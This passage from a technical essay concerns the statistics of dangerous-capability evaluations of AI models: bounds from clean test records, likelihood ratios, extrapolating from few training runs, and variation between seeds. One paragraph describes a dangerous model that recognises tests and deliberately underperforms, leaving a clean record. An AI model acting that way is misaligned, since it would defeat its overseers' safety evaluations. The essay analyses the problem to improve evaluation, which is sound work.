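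Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the same limit in terms of belief. An observer with no prior knowledge of a program who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Anyone who concludes from such a test that it will probably run for a million hours must essentially have believed so already. They apply similar reasoning to a software development method that has succeeded every time it was tried: after $n$ successes, the probability of another is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. By this formula, if a training recipe has had ten clean runs, the chance that the next run will be dangerous is one in twelve.

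They also explain why engineers can extrapolate more safely for bridges than for programs. A bridge fails when a load becomes too great, so tests at high loads help predict the effect of rare ones. Software fails on particular combinations of events, with no gradual build-up that a tester could measure. The elicitation probability is meant to provide such a measure. Forecasting is reasonable where this probability rises smoothly from harmless prompts to harmful ones, but the objection to extrapolating from tests still applies where a rare kind of prompt triggers something quite different.

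Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noting that cheap computers had made much longer tests possible. In such tests, the main doubt is about the test equipment and whatever decides if each result is correct. A three-million-trial test of a language model would have the same problem because it would need an automated grader. If the grader missed half of the dangerous answers, the true upper bound would be twice the reported one. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that testing stops being useful at some fixed rate such as one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on what its maker can afford.

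### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

An upper bound gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible. Kaur instead calculates how far the record should shift belief between two specific rates. If the higher rate is $p_1$ and the lower is $p_0$, the likelihood ratio of a clean record of $n$ independent trials is

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

The new odds in favour of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by $\Lambda$. If the ratio $\Lambda$ is 1, the record is not evidence for either rate.

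Suppose that a model's rate of harmful answers is either 0.001 or 0.0005, and that it gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is then 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, so the result is almost worthless as evidence. If the rates are instead 0.01 and 0.005, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability drops to 7%, which makes the same result strong evidence for the lower rate.

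Kaur calculates how many clean trials it takes to reduce the odds of the higher rate, when the lower one is half as large:

| Higher rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A tester who can run only 100,000 trials cannot halve the odds for a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. At that point, Kaur advises developers to look for another kind of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. It is unknown whether any weapons-related behaviour is that rare.

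These figures assume that the lower rate is half the higher one. That assumption fits a developer's claim to have halved a model's rate of harmful answers. In a rule-out evaluation, the natural alternative to a rate of one in a thousand is a rate of zero, meaning that the model cannot do the task at all. Against that alternative, 693 clean trials are enough to halve the odds that the rate is one in a thousand, about half as many trials as in the table. Clean results are therefore somewhat more informative about capabilities than Kaur's examples suggest, though the number of trials needed still grows tenfold with each tenfold drop in the rate.

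Ten training runs with no exceedance are 0.58 times as likely if the exceedance rate is 10% as if it is 5%, but 0.95 times as likely if the rate is 1% as if it is 0.5%. A developer worried about an outcome that occurs in one run in a hundred therefore learns almost nothing about its rate from ten such runs.

Improving a test can provide far more evidence than lengthening it. A single failure caused by an attack that works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from simple prompts, if the failure rates being compared are 0.001 and 0.0005. If the attack also worked on 85% of safe models, even five independent failures would provide less evidence than that single one. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and such companies stand to gain from the conclusion that skilled attacks beat larger benchmarks. Still,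 the arithmetic is easy to check, though the success rates are only illustrative.

### Fitting a line to ten training runs

A developer with ten fine-tuning runs might extrapolate from their scores instead of doing the many more runs needed to count rare outcomes directly. In the running example, nine runs scored between 0.38 and 0.48, the tenth scored 0.83 and the threshold was 0.60. If the developer has seen only the nine lower scores and fits the line to the top five, it predicts that about one run in 500 will exceed the threshold, whereas the exact upper bound for nine runs with none above the threshold is 28%. Adding the tenth run and refitting the line to the new top five raises the forecast a hundredfold, to about one run in five.

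The choice of scale also matters more as the forecast extends further. From the nine lower scores, the line predicts a score of 0.83 in about one run in a million. If the developer first converts the scores with the formula that Jones and colleagues use for probabilities, the prediction is one in a hundred million, and the data give no reason to prefer one scale over the other.

Forecasts from thousands of prompts are more reliable than forecasts from small samples. The ten highest of 1,000 scores come from the top 1% of the distribution, where extreme value theory may apply, but the five highest of ten come from the top half, which is too broad to treat as a tail. The noise Schwarzer and Niekum calculated was as large as the extrapolation even when they used ten scores out of 44, and it grows with fewer scores. If runs of the same recipe sometimes fall into two separate groups, a line fitted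 to one group gives no information about the other.

Jones and colleagues could also check their forecasts against another 90,000 or so prompts. Someone could run the same check for training runs by forecasting from ten runs in one of the sets of 500 to 1,000 that Lehmann and Paromau collected, then comparing the forecast with the rest of the set. Those runs are mostly of image-recognition models, so a good result would be only preliminary evidence about frontier models.

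### Problems that more data cannot fix

Forecasts, exact bounds and likelihood ratios all depend on how the trials were chosen. If the trials are related, each adds less information than the formulas assume. The same problem arises when different tests are combined. Two tests that each miss 10% of dangerous models will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same models. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in software, where programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone.

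The trials also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 questions from real users of a chatbot. On a scale where 1 means identical, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.19 to each other and 0.055 to the real questions. This doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because ordinary users are not attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with. But without a reason to think that the tests resemble real use, finding no failures in testing puts no upper limit on how often the model will fail in use.

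Small differences in wording can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, rephrasing raised the probability of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. They then predicted the worst case among unseen prompts quite accurately, but under easy conditions. They had split 7,725 rephrased requests at random, so the sample they forecast from included other versions of nearly every request in the unseen set. A forecaster would not have such similar prompts to work from if an attacker invented a new approach.

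Weak elicitation is harder to notice, because it lowers every score together. In the model of testing in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, evaluators report the highest level of danger that any test detects. The probability that they miss a threshold $y^*$ when the true level is $y$ is

$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right),$$

where $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$. For a model one level above the threshold, a constant sensitivity of 2 gives a 14% chance of missing it, and a sensitivity of 0.2 gives 82%. Repeating an insensitive test many times gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and the scores may well lie on a neat straight line.

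If a dangerous model recognises every test and always deliberately underperforms, it will produce the same clean record as a safe one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many trials there are. Kaur points out that all the results then come from a single decision by the model, and adding prompts does not add information about what lies behind that decision. Forecasts fail for the same reason, because they start from elicitation probabilities measured while the model is holding back. Jones and colleagues mention fine-tuning a model to bring out a behaviour as an alternative to forecasting. That might overcome deliberate underperformance, but they warn that such searches can also miss a behaviour that is there.

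## How much do training runs of the same model differ?

If training runs all produce much the same model, a developer gains little from doing ten of them, let alone 59. One run would be enough to show what the recipe does, and averages and upper bounds would seldom lead to different verdicts. Repeated runs differ by a fraction of a percentage point in some published experiments and by almost 40 points in others.

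### Evidence that runs are much alike

*PolyPythias* studied ten full training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same 300 billion tokens of text, but each had a different random seed, which changed the model's starting values and how the documents were packed into batches. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same from seed to seed. On the four tests where every model beat guessing, only two of the fifty runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both scored low, not unexpectedly high, after sudden jumps in the training loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce). Both were also among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, so the rate of outliers at the largest size was not low.

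Jordan (2024) gives a reason to discount many of the smaller differences too. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* is mainly about image classifiers, which are far simpler than today's language models. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, changing only the seed. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy on 10,000 test images. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Those runs were hardly any better at recognising pictures in general, and had just happened to get a few more pictures right in the first half.

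Different runs make different mistakes, and the mistakes are almost unrelated. About 36.2% of the networks got one test picture right and 60.7% got another right. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Each picture is therefore like a separate toss of a weighted coin. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get picture $i$ wrong, the coin tosses alone give the test score a variance of

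$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Jordan subtracts this from the observed variance and multiplies the result by $n/(n-1)$, a small correction, to estimate how much the runs really differ in quality. The estimated standard deviation for pictures of this kind in general is 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 points on the test set.

This noise is much larger on a short test. If the test in the ten-run example had 60 questions, chance alone could give the scores a standard deviation of up to about 0.06. The nine lower runs had a standard deviation of 0.031, so they may not differ in ability at all. The tenth run scored 0.40 above their average, which is much too large a gap for chance to explain.

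Jordan's correction also doesn't account for which questions a run gets right. That is reasonable for image classification, but in a dangerous-capability test one particular question may test the step a novice cannot manage alone. Runs with the same total score can differ a good deal in which questions they get right. The answers of different *PolyPythias* seeds agreed at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) makes the same point about fine-tuning, with an illustration in which two runs both score 60% but only 20% of their predictions overlap.

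Jordan found two exceptions to the general result, both relevant to frontier models. The first is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The correction reduced the standard deviation from 0.80 points to 0.21 for the smaller version, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one, so the larger version's runs really did differ in quality. The second exception is testing on data unlike the training data. Across 1,000 image classifiers, the estimated variation between runs was at least six times as large on three such tests as on the ordinary ones. Dangerous-capability tests often ask for things that are rare in the training data, so they may well be exceptions too.

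### Abilities that only some runs acquire

The strongest evidence that training runs can differ widely comes from abilities that a model either has or lacks. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one model at each size would probably have seen the ability appear suddenly.

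Some researchers think sudden breakthroughs come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure of error and still found the two groups.

Training a full language model hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and randomised its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, repeating the process 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero on the exam. When they made up 10%, the runs split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25% or above. When they made up more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. The training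 loss showed no such split, and its distribution across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak.

These results are less dramatic than they sound, because guessing would score 25% on the four-option exam and the runs differed mainly in whether they answered in the required form. A tester with better prompts might have gotten valid answers from some of the failed runs. Still, a developer who had trained only one model and seen a score near zero could have reached the wrong conclusion about the recipe.

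Runs of larger models can also differ widely. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored around the guessing level or better in every run on the 10% mixture, but its runs split in the same way when exam questions were scarcer. In a separate experiment on English grammar, models with three layers scored around 70%, while most with six layers scored 100% and some scored zero. Runs seem to differ most when a model is close to acquiring an ability, which is also when a rule-out evaluation matters most.

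### Do larger models vary less?

On ordinary measures, training runs of the same model seem to become more alike as model size increases. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of five *PolyPythias* runs at each size, each with a different random seed. Early in training, between about steps 256 and 2,000 of 143,000, the runs' predictions moved sharply apart. They then slowly came back together, faster in larger models, while those of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. For rare words, though, the runs disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. Specialist knowledge about weapons is probably more like the rare words than the common ones.

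*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that chance alone can still move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of text. The design change under study mostly improved accuracy by less than that. In a later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the models trained on at least ten times as many tokens and on better text, and the same change improved results in every matched comparison between standard models. This makes designs easier to compare, but it does not show that the variation between seeds shrank, because the benefit of the change may have grown instead.

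### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Frontier developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning after the initial training, and results on how much runs differ conflict most for this stage. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) used GRPO to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model on puzzles in which it had to write a sum that reaches a target number. In GRPO, the model tries each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. Four runs with different random seeds scored 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7% and 7.7%. No run scored close to the mean of 26.4%, so Pant and colleagues warn readers to treat it with care.

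The collapse depended on the training recipe. Adjusting the difficulty of the puzzles to the model's progress avoided the worst failures, but the same four seeds still varied widely, scoring between 25.1% and 58.9%.

Other groups have found much steadier results. *MLToolBench* (2026) describes a machine-learning agent trained three times from the same starting checkpoint. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers repeated training on programming problems at two model sizes. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the researchers first developed a stable recipe, then ran it three times and fitted a curve to each run to estimate its final level. By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports so much variation that showing a 2-point gain from a new recipe over the old one would take about 99 runs of each.

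| Study | Model | Runs | Spread between runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pant and colleagues, plain GRPO | 3 billion parameters | 4 | Standard deviation 21.6 |
| *What Broke & Why* | Not stated | Not stated | Standard deviation about 5 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, fine-tuning only | 35 billion | 3 | Standard deviation 4.4 |
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | 8 billion | 3 | Fitted final level within about 2 either way |
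| *MLToolBench* | 35 billion | 3 | Standard deviation 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | 3 per setting | Standard deviation 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 3 per setting | Standard deviation about 0.5 or less |

Size alone does not explain the pattern, since two of the 35-billion-parameter results differ by a factor of four. The tasks and the stability of the recipes probably matter as much. (Choi and colleagues' 2,124 fine-tuning runs also included both steady recipes and ones that often collapsed, and the game-playing programs of older reinforcement learning varied more than most of these models.)

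The reassuring results rest on very few runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 1.0 measured from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 6.3. If one run in ten belonged to a very different group, a sample of three runs would include none from that group 73% of the time.

A run can score low without lacking the ability being tested. In the Greek fine-tuning study, the run that scored 68.7 did worst on logic, but it also left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two runs. With another of the study's recipes, changing the seed cut the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a drift towards answering "unknown" rather than a loss of ability. In a rule-out evaluation, a run like that would look safer than other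 runs of the same recipe until somebody prompted it differently.

Averages can also point to the wrong run. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports three GRPO runs of a seven-billion-parameter maths model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Seed | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 44.4% |

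The model trained with seed 42 was the weakest when given one attempt and the strongest when given 256. With only three seeds, this may be chance. But a developer who compared these checkpoints by their average would have ranked that model last, even though an attacker with plenty of attempts would choose it.

### Why two clusters are the worst case for an average

For scores between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$, the variance is at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, a limit reached only when every run scores 0 or 1. A mean estimated from a given number of runs is therefore least reliable when the scores cluster at these two extremes. If all the sampled runs fall in the same cluster, the estimate is wrong but looks reliable because the scores don't vary.

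Suppose one run in ten acquires a dangerous capability and scores 1, while the rest score 0. The true mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.30. The probability that five runs all lack the capability is $0.9^5$, or 59%. In that case, the developer gets five scores of 0, so the estimated mean and standard error are both 0. If the same standard deviation came from a smooth spread of scores, five runs would almost certainly differ enough for the developer to see that others might score higher.

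The developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a capable one, the same number it needs to bound the exceedance rate at 10%. Even then, the average would give little warning, because one success in 29 runs raises it only to 0.03.

### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a recipe

Whether variation between training runs matters depends on what the developer is claiming. It does not matter for a claim about a single model that the company has finished and tested, which is often the case people have in mind when they dismiss the variation.

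| Claim | What the developer has to repeat |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint, with its weights kept secret, is below the threshold | Attempts at the test, but no training |
| The next retrained version will be below it too | The stages of training that will be redone |
| These public weights will stay below it when others fine-tune them | Fine-tuning from these weights |
| Anyone who follows this published recipe will get a model below it | The whole of training |

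A developer can certify a released checkpoint by testing that checkpoint alone, because the way other seeds might have turned out doesn't affect what this one can do. The questions, attempts and elicitation still introduce error, but more training runs would not reduce it.

A developer might train ten checkpoints and release the one with the lowest score on a dangerous-capability test. If the differences are mostly noise of the kind Jordan describes, that checkpoint is no safer than the others and its score is misleadingly low. Based on Jordan's split test, the developer could avoid this problem by choosing the checkpoint with one set of questions and evaluating it with another.

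A claim about a checkpoint also applies only to that checkpoint. If a company repeats its reinforcement learning with a new seed or slightly different data, the training recipe produces a new checkpoint that the old test does not cover. Usually the easiest solution is to test the new checkpoint. The company needs a claim about the recipe only if it wants to skip that test, for example because it updates the model every week and a full evaluation takes a month.

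When a model's weights are public, other people will make the later checkpoints, so the developer cannot test them. But everyone starts from the same base model, so only the later training stages vary, and differences between full training runs are irrelevant. *MLToolBench* uses a single starting checkpoint, so its design suits this question better than that of *PolyPythias*, though three runs are far too few to support a claim about how much the later checkpoints differ.

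### What repeated training at frontier scale would have to show

No published experiment repeats the full training of a frontier model. The largest set of full runs that *PolyPythias* lists consists of ten models with seven billion parameters each, all trained on 210 billion tokens. The intermediate checkpoints of these ten models were not released. Heineman and colleagues consider variation between random seeds too expensive to measure in large models.

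They suggest a substitute that takes less compute, measuring how much the score moves between the last few checkpoints of a single run. In their one-billion-parameter models, benchmarks with more of this movement also varied more between seeds. The correlation is strong, but *What Broke & Why* warns against using movement within a run to decide how many seeds a comparison needs. The substitute would fail if runs fell into two clusters, since the last checkpoints of one run would normally all be in the same cluster.

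If one frontier run could reliably do a dangerous task and another could not, those two runs would be enough to prove that large differences exist. Agreement between two runs would prove much less, because they would still agree 82% of the time if one run in ten acquired the capability. Ruling out a cluster of that size would take 29 runs, as before, all without the capability. At Epoch AI's figure of about $500 million for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, 29 repeats would have cost about $14.5 billion.

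Repeating only the end of training takes far less compute. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different text. Their average scores across ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Finishing the model 29 times from that point would take about as much compute as three full runs. However, all the copies inherit whatever the model learned in the first 90%, so late repeats would reveal little about differences that begin early in training. The sharp divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues observed was over within the first 2%.

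A more practical programme would repeat training at several smaller sizes and track the share of runs that acquire each ability. To support the view that variation is small, the two clusters would have to merge as models grow, on tasks close to the dangerous ones as well as in benchmark averages. Researchers would need to test each checkpoint enough times to separate real differences from noise, and publish results for each task, since runs with equal totals can have different abilities. They would also need to test models at the point where some runs succeed and others fail. If every run scores zero, the experiment shows only that the models are too weak for the task, and runs of a larger model trained with the same recipe may still differ.
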